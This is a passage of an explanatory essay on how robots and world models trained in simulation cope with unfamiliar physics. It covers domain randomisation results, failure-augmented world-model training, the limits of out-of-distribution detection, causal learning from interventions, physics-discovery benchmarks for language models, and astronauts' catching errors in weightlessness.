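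The theorem assumes that training finds the best average policy and that the robot can recover from its experiments. A robot that squeezes a glass to find out how fragile it is may break it and not get a second attempt. Chen and colleagues show that when the robot cannot recover, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible rate.

When the uncertain quantities vary continuously, the bound also depends on how often a random draw comes close to the real world. Doubling the ranges of ten independent quantities makes such a draw about a thousand times rarer and weakens the main term of the bound by the same factor. *F4R* (2026) suggests that wide ranges can hurt a real robot's performance, which the weaker bound alone does not prove. The paper compared training with broad randomisation to training with randomisation concentrated around failures already diagnosed on a real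 robot, and suggests that the broad version may have widened the sim-to-real gap and left too little practice on the relevant cases.

The most important assumption is that the family includes the real world. Suppose the real table has a film of syrup on it, so that the puck slows down in proportion to its speed. The first push, at 1.4 metres per second, again moves it 25 centimetres. The policy infers that μ is 0.4 and pushes at 1.98 metres per second, but the puck slides only 35 centimetres. No fixed value of μ fits both pushes, and nothing in training determines what the policy will do next. The kinds of friction that might occur must therefore be specified in advance, even though the value of the friction need not be.

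OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known example of the method. In 2018 the company used only simulation to train the hand to turn a block, randomly varying friction and appearance. A year later it used the same approach to manipulate a Rubik's cube, automatically widening the range of variation as the network improved. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers. The hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26.

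The hand also kept working, though less well, when people put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together. The simulator had included neither change. Practice in many simulated worlds can therefore help outside the family, if the learned responses happen to suit the new situation. The argument allows for this general assumption, and it held for the glove, but we cannot tell from the theorem when it will hold.

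### Robots trained in simulation in 2026

Hickok's benchmark used a robot arm with parts costing about $120 to $150 and a detailed simulation of it. The tasks included putting household objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Five policies that had not been trained on the real setup ran both in the simulator and on the physical arm, and some of the objects were new to them.

The simulator overestimated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points, but the five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm. An error that makes a task too easy for every policy can leave their order unchanged. A developer could therefore use this simulator to choose between policies, but not to decide whether one is reliable enough to use. Other simulators may not rank policies as accurately. Hickok cites a separate comparison of five policies, based on 1,115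 real trials, in which an established simulator's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

The best system on the benchmark was a language model that wrote code to control the arm and used a learned policy for grasping. It succeeded in 29 of 45 real-world trials, compared with 24 for the learned policy alone. The language model had knowledge from outside the simulator, so its success is not evidence about what was learned in simulation.

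*AffordSim* (2026) reports much lower success for five policies trained on simulated demonstrations, each of which attempted each of four real tasks ten times. The best policy averaged 25%, with 40% for putting a banana on a plate and 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. That policy and the second best, which averaged 23%, were vision-language-action models. The other three averaged 8%, 3% and 0%. This fits the idea that earlier training on other data helps, although the models differ in other ways too.

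Simulation can teach a robot more than a small amount of real data can. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on three tasks that combine walking with handling objects. With 100 demonstrations per task, policies trained on simulated data succeeded 43.3% of the time on the real robot, and those trained on real data succeeded 46.7% of the time. With 800 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 66.7%. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position, the table or the objects, a policy trained on varied simulated data succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for one trained on 100 real demonstrations. The simulated data covered more of these changes, so the result shows the value of broad coverage rather than an ability to handle situations the data didn't cover.

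The choice of which features to vary also matters. In more than 10,000 real trials, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, found that varying the table height and camera position in simulation helped more than varying textures or lighting. Redrawing the random features at every step also worked better than keeping them fixed for a whole attempt. This would not work for the puck, because if friction changed after every push, the robot could not use one push to plan the next. But most of the features in the study were visual, and a robot needs to ignore those rather than measure them.

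### Adding failures to the training data

Developers also train world models on recordings of robots, then use the models to test policies without a physical robot. Most of these recordings show people successfully guiding a robot through a task. If the gripper is well placed in every clip and the cup always rises, the clips fit both the rule "closing the gripper lifts the cup" and the rule "closing a well-placed gripper lifts the cup". A world model that learns the first rule will predict success even for a policy that places the gripper badly, and developers most need to catch such policies in testing.

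Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested how well five pretrained world models predict the motion of objects. Each model received an opening image and a series of robot movements, and had to generate the next 16 frames. The researchers tracked points on the objects and compared their positions with the true ones. A forecast that nothing would move had an average error of 9.38 pixels. The best model reduced this by only 10.4%, and two models did worse than the no-motion forecast. *WorldFailBench* (2026), another benchmark, found substantial gaps in how seven world models simulated policy failures.

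To supply the missing experience, Zhao and colleagues took successful simulated grasps and shifted the gripper, rotated it or changed when it closed. This produced about 62,000 recordings covering 96 objects, in which some objects slipped, tilted or slid away. They trained three of the models further on a selection of clips, 45% of which involved failure. They also added two training goals. One gave extra weight to the small part of the image around the object, and the other rewarded the network for following the same points on an object's surface from frame to frame.

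Training on new data with extra goals reduced the object error of Cosmos3 Nano, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, by 28% on simulated tests, from 9.07 to 6.51 pixels. Most of this improvement came from the new data, which reduced the error to 6.81 pixels without the extra goals. For objects absent from the new data, the error fell by 35%. The model also became better at predicting how the outcomes of two different actions would differ. Before the extra training, its predictions of this difference were worse than assuming no difference at all.

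The evidence from real robots is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues only checked how closely the model's generated video matched real recordings. They did not use the model to control a robot or choose between policies. The match improved by 1.04 decibels on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, and by 0.68 decibels on 100 clips from 300 new recordings of real failures. These gains mean roughly 21% and 14% less squared error per pixel. But for DreamDojo, another of the three models, object error in simulation rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, and the match to DROID got slightly worse.

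A smaller experiment suggests that the simulated failures accounted for only part of the real-world gain. Zhao and colleagues trained Cosmos3 Nano on 1,536 simulated clips of successful holding, and compared it with a version trained on the same number of clips, half of which showed a closing gripper failing to secure the object. Training on successes alone improved the match to DROID by 0.67 decibels and to the real failures by 0.43. Replacing half of the successes with failures added another 0.14 decibels in each case.

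Including failures in the training data made more difference to predictions of object motion, which are closer to what a developer needs. In simulated tests of this type of failed grasp, training on both failures and successes reduced the object error by 18% compared with training on successes alone. But it raised the error on successful holding from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels. A model needs both kinds of clip to learn how an object moves when the gripper knocks it and how it stays put in a firm grip.

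Successful demonstrations leave out failures, so adding more of them would not fill this gap. *ProWorld* (2026) therefore trains a robot world model on simulated failures as well. A simulator can produce thousands of failures without breaking anything, but slips and collisions depend on friction and contact, which simulators represent poorly. If a simulated mug slides where a real one would tip over, the world model will learn the wrong failure. To find out whether simulated failures make these models better at testing policies, researchers would have to compare the failures a model predicts with those of the same policies on a real robot.

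## Noticing that a situation is new and testing it

A world model trained only on successful grasps would do less harm if it came with a warning for grasps unlike its training data. A detector can flag an unfamiliar input, such as a gripper at an angle that no training clip shows, before anything happens. But if the scene looks familiar and only an underlying mechanism has changed, the input contains nothing to flag, and the change can be detected only when a prediction fails.

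A system can notice quickly that a situation is new. A thirtieth of a second after its release, a ball has fallen 5.5 millimetres on Earth but only 0.9 on the Moon, so a system with a camera accurate to a millimetre would detect the difference in the next frame. If the ball is instead filled with water, the system would not see a difference until the ball bounced badly.

### Warnings before the outcome

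One kind of detector computes a density score, which estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, and flags inputs that score below a threshold. Another kind uses an ensemble of networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and flags inputs on which the networks disagree.

A density is a probability per unit of some measurement, so the score depends on which quantity is measured. If drops are equally likely from any height between 1 and 5 centimetres, all those heights have the same density. If landing speeds are recorded instead, the density is proportional to the speed, and a 5-centimetre drop scores 2.2 times as high as a 1-centimetre drop. The same threshold rule could therefore flag the lower drops when speeds are recorded and none when heights are recorded.

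High dimensions cause a worse problem. Suppose the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph varied independently, each following a bell curve around its average. An image with every value exactly at its average would have a density about 10^667 times that of a typical training image, so the detector would give it the highest possible familiarity score, even though no training image looks like it. Real pixels are not independent, but the example shows that a point can have a high density without any training examples near it.

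Ensembles fail for a different reason. Disagreement between the networks measures only the part of their error that varies from one network to another, and misses the part they all share. For example, if ReLU networks were trained on the first 0.3 seconds of a fall, their predictions would all continue in nearly straight lines, so every network would predict that the ball falls about half as far in one second as it really does. Similarly, the networks trained without strong cyclones all wrongly predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken.

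### When no detector can work

Better detectors could avoid some, but not all, of these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In the simplest version of their problem, a learner uses only familiar cases to choose a detector from a fixed set of rules. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the detector's error approaches that of the best rule in the set, at a rate that holds for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases the detector might meet.

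A system cannot learn the best way to detect unfamiliar cases from familiar ones alone if the two can look the same. Suppose all the training balls are empty, but some of the balls in use contain hidden water. If one ball in ten contains water, the best detector accepts every ball and is wrong 10% of the time. If nine in ten do, the best detector flags every ball and is also wrong 10% of the time. The training data are the same in both situations, so a system cannot learn from them which rule to use. A detector that flags half of the balls at random is wrong half of the time, 40 percentage points worse than the best rule. Flagging any other share of the balls at random does worse than that in one of the two situations.

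Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never look alike. Suppose that in use, a quarter of drops are from familiar heights of 1 to 2 centimetres, a quarter are from familiar heights of 4 to 5 centimetres, and half are from unfamiliar heights. Each rule accepts a single unbroken range of heights as familiar. If the unfamiliar drops are all from 10 centimetres, accepting everything between 1 and 5 gives no errors. If they are all from 3 centimetres, that rule is wrong for half of all drops, and the best rule accepts only one of the two familiar groups and is wrong for a quarter. Since the training data do not show where the unfamiliar drops will be, any rule learned from them will have an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than the best rule's in one of the two cases.

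Fang and colleagues proved more generally that, even without any overlap, detection is unlearnable if the rules have a finite VC dimension and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can divide in every possible way, and it is 2 for single ranges of heights.

They also found settings in which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible inputs, no input occurs in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and the available rules can pick out any set of inputs, a detector can accept the inputs it has seen and flag the rest. But camera images have far too many possible values for this to be practical. Like the impossibility results for domain adaptation, these theorems concern the worst case. A detector may work well on the shifts that occur in practice, but its designer has to assume something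 about where unfamiliar cases will lie.

### Detecting errors in a world model

Researchers have borrowed the word "hallucination" from work on language models for a world model's output that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They found three kinds of hallucination, each from a different stage of the model:

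- The part that compresses images may misrepresent the scene. Given an unfamiliar maze, for instance, it might put the player in the right place but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The part that predicts the next state may ignore the action.
- Errors may build up over many steps until something impossible happens, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in the game Pong.

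Hansen and Wang then tested three warning signals that do not require knowing the true outcome. The first is how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and compressed again. The second is how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps of noise removal. The third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. They divided each signal by how much the scene normally changes, because busy scenes raise all three.

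On about 9,000 clips kept out of training, each signal's rank correlation with prediction quality had a magnitude of about 0.80, where 1 would mean the signal ordered the clips perfectly. The clips came from the 200 familiar tasks, so the result mainly concerns parts of those tasks that the training data covered thinly. On ten tasks absent from training, the first signal averaged 3.8, and it fell to about 1 after the researchers trained the whole model on human play in those tasks. When they instead retrained only the part that predicts the next state, using recordings of random actions, the predictions improved slightly but the signal rose to 4.2.

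All three signals depend only on the model's own outputs. If a model trained on Earth predicts the fall of a ball on the Moon, every random starting point could lead to the same confident, wrong prediction. The spread between predictions also reflects both ignorance and chance, since a model that has correctly learned the odds of a coin toss should sometimes predict heads and sometimes tails. *MEND* (2026) describes a detector that scores each patch of a predicted scene, and a procedure that moves suspicious patches towards states that look valid. This might restore a cup that has vanished, but it would not correct the prediction for the ball on the Moon, because an Earth-like fall already looks valid.

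A warning is more useful if the learner can respond by collecting data. Hansen and Wang used their model to simulate several series of actions in the unfamiliar tasks, then carried out the series with the highest warning signal. Training on 50 recordings per task gathered this way raised the model's average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings of experts or of people playing raised it to 0.362, but the same number of recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the choice of actions seems to have mattered as well as the amount of data.

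### What a push reveals

Some questions cannot be answered by watching, however long the record. Suppose two carts stand side by side on a track, with their machinery under a cover. Once a minute each cart either jerks forward or stays still, and a camera records these results:

| | Right cart moves | Right cart stays still |
|---|---|---|
| Left cart moves | 45% | 5% |
| Left cart stays still | 5% | 45% |

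A motor might move the left cart half the time, with a linkage that makes the right cart do the same as the left nine times out of ten. Or the motor might move the right cart half the time, with a linkage that makes the left cart do the same as the right nine times out of ten. Both mechanisms produce exactly this table, so no amount of extra film would distinguish them.

Pushing the left cart distinguishes the two mechanisms. The right cart moves after 90% of pushes under the first mechanism and 50% under the second, which is the same as without a push. An observer who pushes ten times and chooses the first mechanism if the right cart moves at least eight times will be right about 93% of the time if the first mechanism is the true one and 95% if the second is. In the notation of causal models, P(right moves | left moves) is 0.9 for both mechanisms, but P(right moves | do(left moves)) is 0.9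 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The word "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the value from outside.

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, built more realistic examples in simulation. A ball rolls into a tower whose blocks have the density of wood or of steel, and a robot pours a liquid as thin as water or as thick as honey. The scene and the action stay nearly the same while the outcome changes. Thorpe and colleagues argue that models trained to predict observations fail on such cases because of their training data and objective, regardless of the network's design. No model could predict both outcomes correctly from identical images, though, so failures on these tests reflect missing information as much as poor use of it.

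The carts are a typical case. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved their causal hierarchy theorem, which states that complete knowledge of a system's observed statistics is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions on it. The exceptions make up a vanishing share of possible systems. A learner may still answer particular questions if it makes further assumptions. For example, if a faster camera showed the left cart always moving first, and the observer could rule out a hidden motor that drives both carts with a delay, the observer would not need to push either cart.

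### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know if it already makes good decisions under many interventions. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Before it decides, someone may intervene on the environment and tell the agent what they changed. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

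The carts illustrate the main idea of the proof. An agent bets on whether the right cart will move, and wins a point if it is correct. Someone pushes the left cart with probability p, which the agent knows, and otherwise holds the right cart still. If a push on the left cart moves the right one with probability q, the right cart moves with probability pq, so an ideal agent bets on movement whenever pq is more than 1/2.

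An outsider can learn a causal fact from the agent's bets alone by raising p slowly and watching for when the agent changes its bet. If that happens at p = 0.56, then q is 1/(2 × 0.56), or about 0.9, and the left cart drives the right one. If the agent never prefers to bet on movement, q is at most one half.

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all environments, the best decisions under all mixtures of such interventions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the score, including variables the agent cannot see. The decisions of an agent with some regret determine an approximate model, and when the regret is small, the model's largest possible error grows in proportion to it. In the betting example, an agent with a regret of 0.1 points might change its bet too early or too late, which would put the estimate of q off by up to about 10%. They also proved that,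 conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under these interventions.

The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes the task easier, so an agent that has to detect the change by itself needs at least as much knowledge. The theorem also requires good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment, a condition that is much harder to meet. An agent that copes with fewer changes may know only part of the causal model, so the theorem does not imply that today's robots or video models have learned a causal model.

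The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the score by changing the environment. This assumption suits a forecaster or a doctor making a diagnosis, but not a robot that pushes a cup. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that extension. Richens and Everitt also co-wrote *General agents contain world models* (2025), which presents a related theorem.

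Here, an agent has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that someone who saw its decisions under enough interventions could reconstruct the model from them. The agent need not store the model in any recognisable form. The theorem also does not explain how to train such an agent. If the training data fit both mechanisms for the carts, an agent that makes no further assumption cannot determine which bet to make after a push.

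### Interventions in passive records

A system may not have to act for itself to learn causes, because passive records are full of interventions. A language model that reads a laboratory report of what happened when somebody pushed the left cart gains that evidence without touching anything. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the statistics of a system left alone, and a report of an experiment comes from a system that somebody disturbed. Thorpe and colleagues similarly accept that a learner may recover the dynamics from rich enough interventions or with strong physical assumptions.

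The evidence is useful only if the reader knows which values somebody set and how they chose when to set them. If people pushed the left cart only when they heard the right cart's motor start, the pushes would look effective in the report even if they had no effect. Randomly timed pushes avoid this problem, but most human actions on film are not random.

Reports of experiments also cover general laws better than particular objects. A robot can learn from a textbook how a full bottle tips differently from an empty one, but not whether the opaque bottle on the table is full. To find that out, it has to lift or push the bottle, or ask someone who has.

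### Models trained on actions and their results

Recordings of robots usually include the commands the robots received, so a world model can learn what follows from each action. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models perform under new conditions. They built eight simulated environments and trained a separate video model for each. Each model receives a single frame and a series of actions, and generates the rest of the video. The table gives the average squared error in the parts of the image that move, multiplied by 1,000.

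| Environment | What changed in the test | Error on familiar conditions | Error on changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Positions or number of cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 |
| Stacking cubes | Direction of the target | 10.93 | 13.40 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of the rope | 2.61 | 12.86 |
| Moving a cloth | Size and starting arrangement | 63.68 | 93.67 |
| Pushing sand | Amount or layout of the sand | 6.22 | 15.54 |
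| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.81 | 14.21 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | Range of movement | 13.45 | 53.80 |
| Two-joint arm | Position of the goal | 5.63 | 8.89 |

Xue and colleagues emphasise the robot arm and the cloth, where the error rose most in absolute terms, but the largest relative increase was for the rope. The training ropes were 2.0 to 2.8 metres long, and the error nearly quintupled on a 3.1-metre test rope, which was only 11% longer than the longest of them. For pushing cubes, the error fell under the new conditions, probably because the test clips happened to be easier to predict. The differences in the table therefore reflect both novelty and how hard each set of clips is to predict.

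Larger models helped somewhat, unlike in Kang and colleagues' experiments with simulated balls. For the robot arm, a model with about 800 million parameters had less error over the whole image than one with about 200 million: 32% less under changed conditions and 19% less under familiar ones. The larger model's error was still 3.8 times as large under changed conditions as under familiar ones.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar places

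Even when the actions are recorded, a model may not learn what they do if each situation nearly always comes with the same action. In Push-T, a common simulated task, a small disc is used to push a T-shaped block into position. An expert whose disc is far from the block almost always moves it towards the block. The recordings therefore fit two rules equally well, that the disc goes where the command sends it and that a distant disc moves towards the block, and a model that learns the second can ignore the command.

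Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnyGoal* by creating eight new tasks from four existing ones. In Avoid-T, for example, the disc has to stay away from the block. They trained each model only on expert recordings of the original task. Statistical checks confirmed that the positions and actions in the new tasks were each within the range of the recordings and common enough there. Only the combinations were rare. A detector that examined each quantity separately would therefore raise no alarm. One based on a joint density score might, and Nam and colleagues used such a score to measure how unusual the combinations were.

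Every kind of model tested failed on some of the new tasks. To find out whether errors in interpreting the images were responsible, the researchers also trained networks that received the true positions of everything in the scene. These networks planned at least as well as before in tasks that only required moving through free space, but in tasks that required precise contact with an object, their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Errors in interpreting the images therefore cannot explain the whole failure.

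Contact is harder because the effects of familiar parts no longer combine simply. A command to move left has the same effect everywhere in free space, but next to a block its effect depends on where and at what angle the disc touches the block. A model trained on the position and the command separately may therefore still mispredict their combined effect. Nam and colleagues point out that a model would not need training on every combination if each part of the outcome depended on only a few quantities and the training data covered the combinations of those few.

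They also checked whether the models were ignoring commands by keeping the scene fixed, replacing the command with others, and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less in the regions where the experts' behaviour was most predictable, as one would expect from a model that had learned the experts' habits. This evidence is indirect, because a small response to a command can sometimes be correct.

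Better predictions did not always lead to better plans. In a task where the only moving object was a dot in two rooms, the models that worked from images made more accurate predictions in the new task than in the original one but planned worse, so checking only the prediction error would not have revealed the problem.

### Working out hidden physics from a short trial

Neither of these benchmarks lets a model try something first and use the result. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) adds this step. A robot or simulated arm first makes some exploratory movements. A network then compresses the actions and 12 frames of the result into 64 numbers, which a world model uses for every later prediction in the same scene.

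The developers do not have to tell the network which physical properties matter. They group the training recordings by physical configuration, such as a particular friction and mass. The world model then has to predict part of one recording using a clip from another in the same group. The two recordings show different movements, so the clip is useful mainly for what it shows about the physics they share.

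The researchers trained on 135 configurations in each of four simulated environments and tested on 15 others. The table shows how often a planner reached its goal in 75 attempts, using the same world model with no clip, a clip, or the true physical values.

| Task | Hidden properties | No clip | With clip | With true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Centre of mass | 53.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% |
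| Moving a two-joint arm | Resistance of the joints | 52.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| Bouncing a ball into a cup | Energy lost in the bounce | 44.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Sliding a puck | Mass, friction and air drag | 26.7% | 56.0% | 66.7% |

The gains for the ball and the puck are large. For the block, the clip led to only seven more successes in 75 attempts, which could be partly luck. Extending the world model's ordinary memory from 3 frames to 15 helped much less, or not at all, probably because each prediction starts from a single image, so the extra memory soon contains only the model's own predictions.

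Besides testing new configurations, Luo and colleagues separately tested resistance values above and below the training range for one joint of the two-joint arm. The model that received the true values had been more accurate within the range, but its predictions became much worse on both sides of it. The predictions of the model that used a clip worsened less. The researchers suggest that this model had learned patterns of movement instead of relying too closely on particular numbers. A clip of a slightly stiffer arm may still resemble the training clips, but the network has never received a resistance value beyond the range.

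This is encouraging evidence of extrapolation, but it concerns one property in one simulated environment, with the form of the law unchanged. Like domain randomisation, the method relies on training that includes the relevant kind of variation. It also requires a trial that reveals the hidden property, since a clip in which the ball never touches the table contains no evidence about how well the ball bounces. The method assumes that the physics stays the same after the trial, so a change in the wind would make the 64 numbers out of date.

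### Experiments to find an altered law

PhysiCalWorld is trained in advance on many versions of the same law. Zheng, Tam and colleagues designed NewtonBench (2025) to test whether a language model can find a law that it has not seen. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of 324 tasks, each with an altered version of a known law, in 12 areas of physics. The language model chooses the conditions of each experiment, receives the result and must eventually write down the equation.

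Suppose an altered law makes gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.5 instead of 2. A model that relies on memory will answer 2, but a model that measures the force, doubles the distance and measures again will find that the force falls by a factor of 5.7 instead of 4, and can calculate the power from that. It would need more measurements to check whether the force follows a power law at all. In the harder tasks, the altered law is one part of a larger system, so the model cannot measure the force directly and has to work backwards through other equations.

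Zheng and colleagues found that the models of 2025 could discover some of the altered laws, but their success fell steeply as the systems became more complex, and even a little noise in the measurements greatly reduced it. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for an equation that fitted the data they already had, without testing it under other conditions.

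*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses the benchmark with newer models, including several from Google's Gemini family, but without measurement noise. Another language model judges whether each equation has the right form, regardless of the values of its constants. A separate score measures the error of the equation's predictions on 5,000 new inputs. An equation of the wrong form can still predict well over the range of those inputs.

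Even at its hardest, NewtonBench leaves out an important part of the problem. It gives the model the relevant variables from the start, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes, and tells it that there is a law to find. The test in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a model notices that something is new. A language model explores simulated rooms of movable balls. One room follows ordinary physics, and each of the other basic scenes changes one law. The ordinary room also contains a grey tile that has no effect. The researchers can therefore measure false alarms, in which the model reports a strange law in that room or attributes one to the tile, as well as missed changes.

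ARC-AGI-3 tests learning by acting, but it involves no physics. Its game-like environments come with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments.

A high score on such a test is evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. It is weaker evidence that the system could do the same in a physical situation, because in a game the system receives the exact result of each move. A robot has to judge the result of a push through noisy sensors, and may need many pushes to learn what it could learn from one move in a game.

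## How human learners compare

People predict physical events using different abilities, which can give different answers about the same thrown ball. Someone who catches it uses perception and motor skill, someone who says where it will land makes an explicit judgement, and an engineer who calculates its path uses taught science and other people's measurements. People supposedly pick up physical laws from everyday life and extend them easily to new conditions, whereas neural networks can fail outside their training range. This contrast treats human prediction as a single ability.

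### Catching a ball in orbit

Weightlessness tests people's motor skills when the mechanism behind an object's motion has changed. A ball pushed towards the floor speeds up on the ground, but in an orbiting spacecraft it keeps a constant speed relative to the cabin, because the ball and the cabin are falling around the Earth together.

Astronauts on the Neurolab space shuttle mission in 1998 caught balls in weightlessness. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017), a review of how people cope with unfamiliar gravity, describes the experiment. The balls moved down towards the astronaut's hand at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. The task was easy and the astronauts always caught the ball, so the evidence is in their timing. On the third day of the flight, they consistently started moving earlier before contact than they did on Earth. They then briefly reversed the rotation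 of the forearm, possibly because they could see that the ball was arriving later than expected.

An early start is what we would expect from someone who assumes that the ball will speed up. Suppose a catcher starts to move when the ball seems to be a time τ away. If the ball's current speed is v and the catcher assumes Earth's gravity g, the ball is then at a distance of vτ + gτ²/2. A ball that keeps a constant speed takes longer than τ to cover that distance, so the catcher starts too early by

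gτ²/(2v)

If τ is 0.2 seconds, this error is 0.28 seconds for the slowest ball and 0.07 for the fastest. These figures are for an idealised catcher who relies entirely on the assumption of Earth's gravity, and are not the astronauts' measured errors.

The astronauts repeated the task on the ninth and fifteenth days. Their movements became smoother but still started too early, and even on the last test their hands did not speed up and slow down as they would have on Earth. They had not practised the task between tests, although they had spent two weeks among floating objects. The French research agency CNRS said in a statement, reproduced in SpaceRef's *There's baseball*, that studying how people form or revise such expectations would take a longer flight.

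### Why practice corrects so little

Human vision is poor at judging acceleration, so people watching a ball get little warning that it is not speeding up. *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*, a review of the brain research, concludes that people have probably internalised the effects of gravity. In one experiment it describes, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. This affected people's timing only for objects that moved vertically as they would under gravity. Disrupting an area that processes visual motion affected their timing for every kind of motion tested.

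Jörges and López-Moliner describe the expectation of Earth's gravity as a strong prior. In the Bayesian account of perception, people combine their prior beliefs with what they sense, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty. Suppose a person expects, from long experience, a downward acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared with an uncertainty of 0.5, while one look at a ball in orbit suggests zero with an uncertainty of 5. The prior then has a hundred times the weight of the look, and the combined estimate is 9.7. It would take a hundred equally informative looks to bring the estimate down to 4.9.

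A learner of this kind would improve slowly but keep improving, whereas participants trained in virtual reality soon stopped improving. They watched an image of a falling ball and had to punch a real one as it emerged from behind the screen. When the image moved at constant speed, their timing improved over only the first five or six attempts and remained worse than for accelerating balls. Their timing for accelerating balls did not change, so they had apparently not revised their expectation of gravity.

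They may instead have learned to wait longer before moving. Their timing settled at about 123 milliseconds before contact, roughly the shortest time in which a person can respond to what they see. In the formula above, reducing τ from 0.2 to 0.123 seconds cuts the error for a ball moving at 0.7 metres per second from 0.28 to 0.11 seconds. A person can therefore get much better at the task without learning the new law of motion, just as a network can predict orbits well without representing gravity correctly.

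Critics pointed out a flaw in this experiment: for the slowest balls, the image suggested that people had 214 milliseconds to hit the target, but the real ball was within reach for only 24. Jörges and López-Moliner reply that this discrepancy almost disappeared for the fastest balls, which people still punched too early. A more general difficulty is that participants could feel normal gravity throughout. In aircraft that fly in arcs to produce brief weightlessness, people expected downward-moving balls to slow down. Each weightless period followed a period of extra heaviness, and the balance organs in the inner ear seem to have responded to the sudden change as though gravity had started pulling upwards.

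Other evidence suggests that people can at least partly adapt to unfamiliar gravity. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, asked people to intercept simulated fly balls that disappeared from view for part of their flight. When the ball did not move as it would under normal gravity, people who had never seen such flights made errors consistent with expecting normal gravity. Those who had already watched the altered flights without interruption also took the change into account. During weightless periods on aircraft, people quickly learn how tightly to grip an object but are slow to correct their timing when catching one.

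People may also keep separate expectations for gravity and air resistance. Jörges and López-Moliner suggest that the expectation for gravity is fairly fixed, while the one for air resistance depends on the object, though they note that researchers have yet to study this systematically. If so, someone could switch from tennis to table tennis without relearning how things fall.

The astronauts who assumed Earth's gravity when catching a ball made a mistake similar to that of the weather networks trained without strong tropical storms, which predicted that a Category 5 hurricane would weaken. Both learners' expectations were biased towards familiar conditions. Assuming Earth's gravity is still sensible for people, because they almost always catch balls under it.

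### Explicit judgements about motion

People can reason about weightlessness better than they can catch a ball in it. In *Mental imagery of object motion in weightlessness*, astronauts imagined throwing a ball and catching it on its return, either under normal gravity or in weightlessness. When they imagined weightlessness, they threw more slowly and waited longer for the ball to return. Eight people who did the task only in a laboratory showed a similar pattern. They got the direction of the effect right without having been in orbit, although the experiment does not show that they could predict the exact timing.

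Explicit judgement can also be wrong about everyday conditions. When a ball rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table, it travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Many people think it will keep curving, an error that McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) made famous in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*. For *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) asked college students and children aged 4 to 12 to draw the ball's path. The youngest children did as well as the college students, while school-age children were more likely to draw a curve, so answers did not improve steadily with years of experience with moving objects. The older children may have formed a mistaken rule that the younger ones did not yet have, but the pattern alone does not prove it.

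A sizeable minority of students believe that objects fall at a constant speed, and most people believe that heavier objects fall faster than lighter ones. Air resistance does make the heavier of two balls of the same size fall slightly faster, but people without training in physics greatly overestimate the difference. When people try to intercept a falling ball, however, they usually act as though it will accelerate, so a person can hold a false belief about falling and still time a catch correctly.

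People do better when a problem is familiar, such as predicting the path of water leaving a curved hose, or when they can watch the possible motions and choose the one that looks natural. This suggests that a drawing of a tube does not always prompt them to use what they know.

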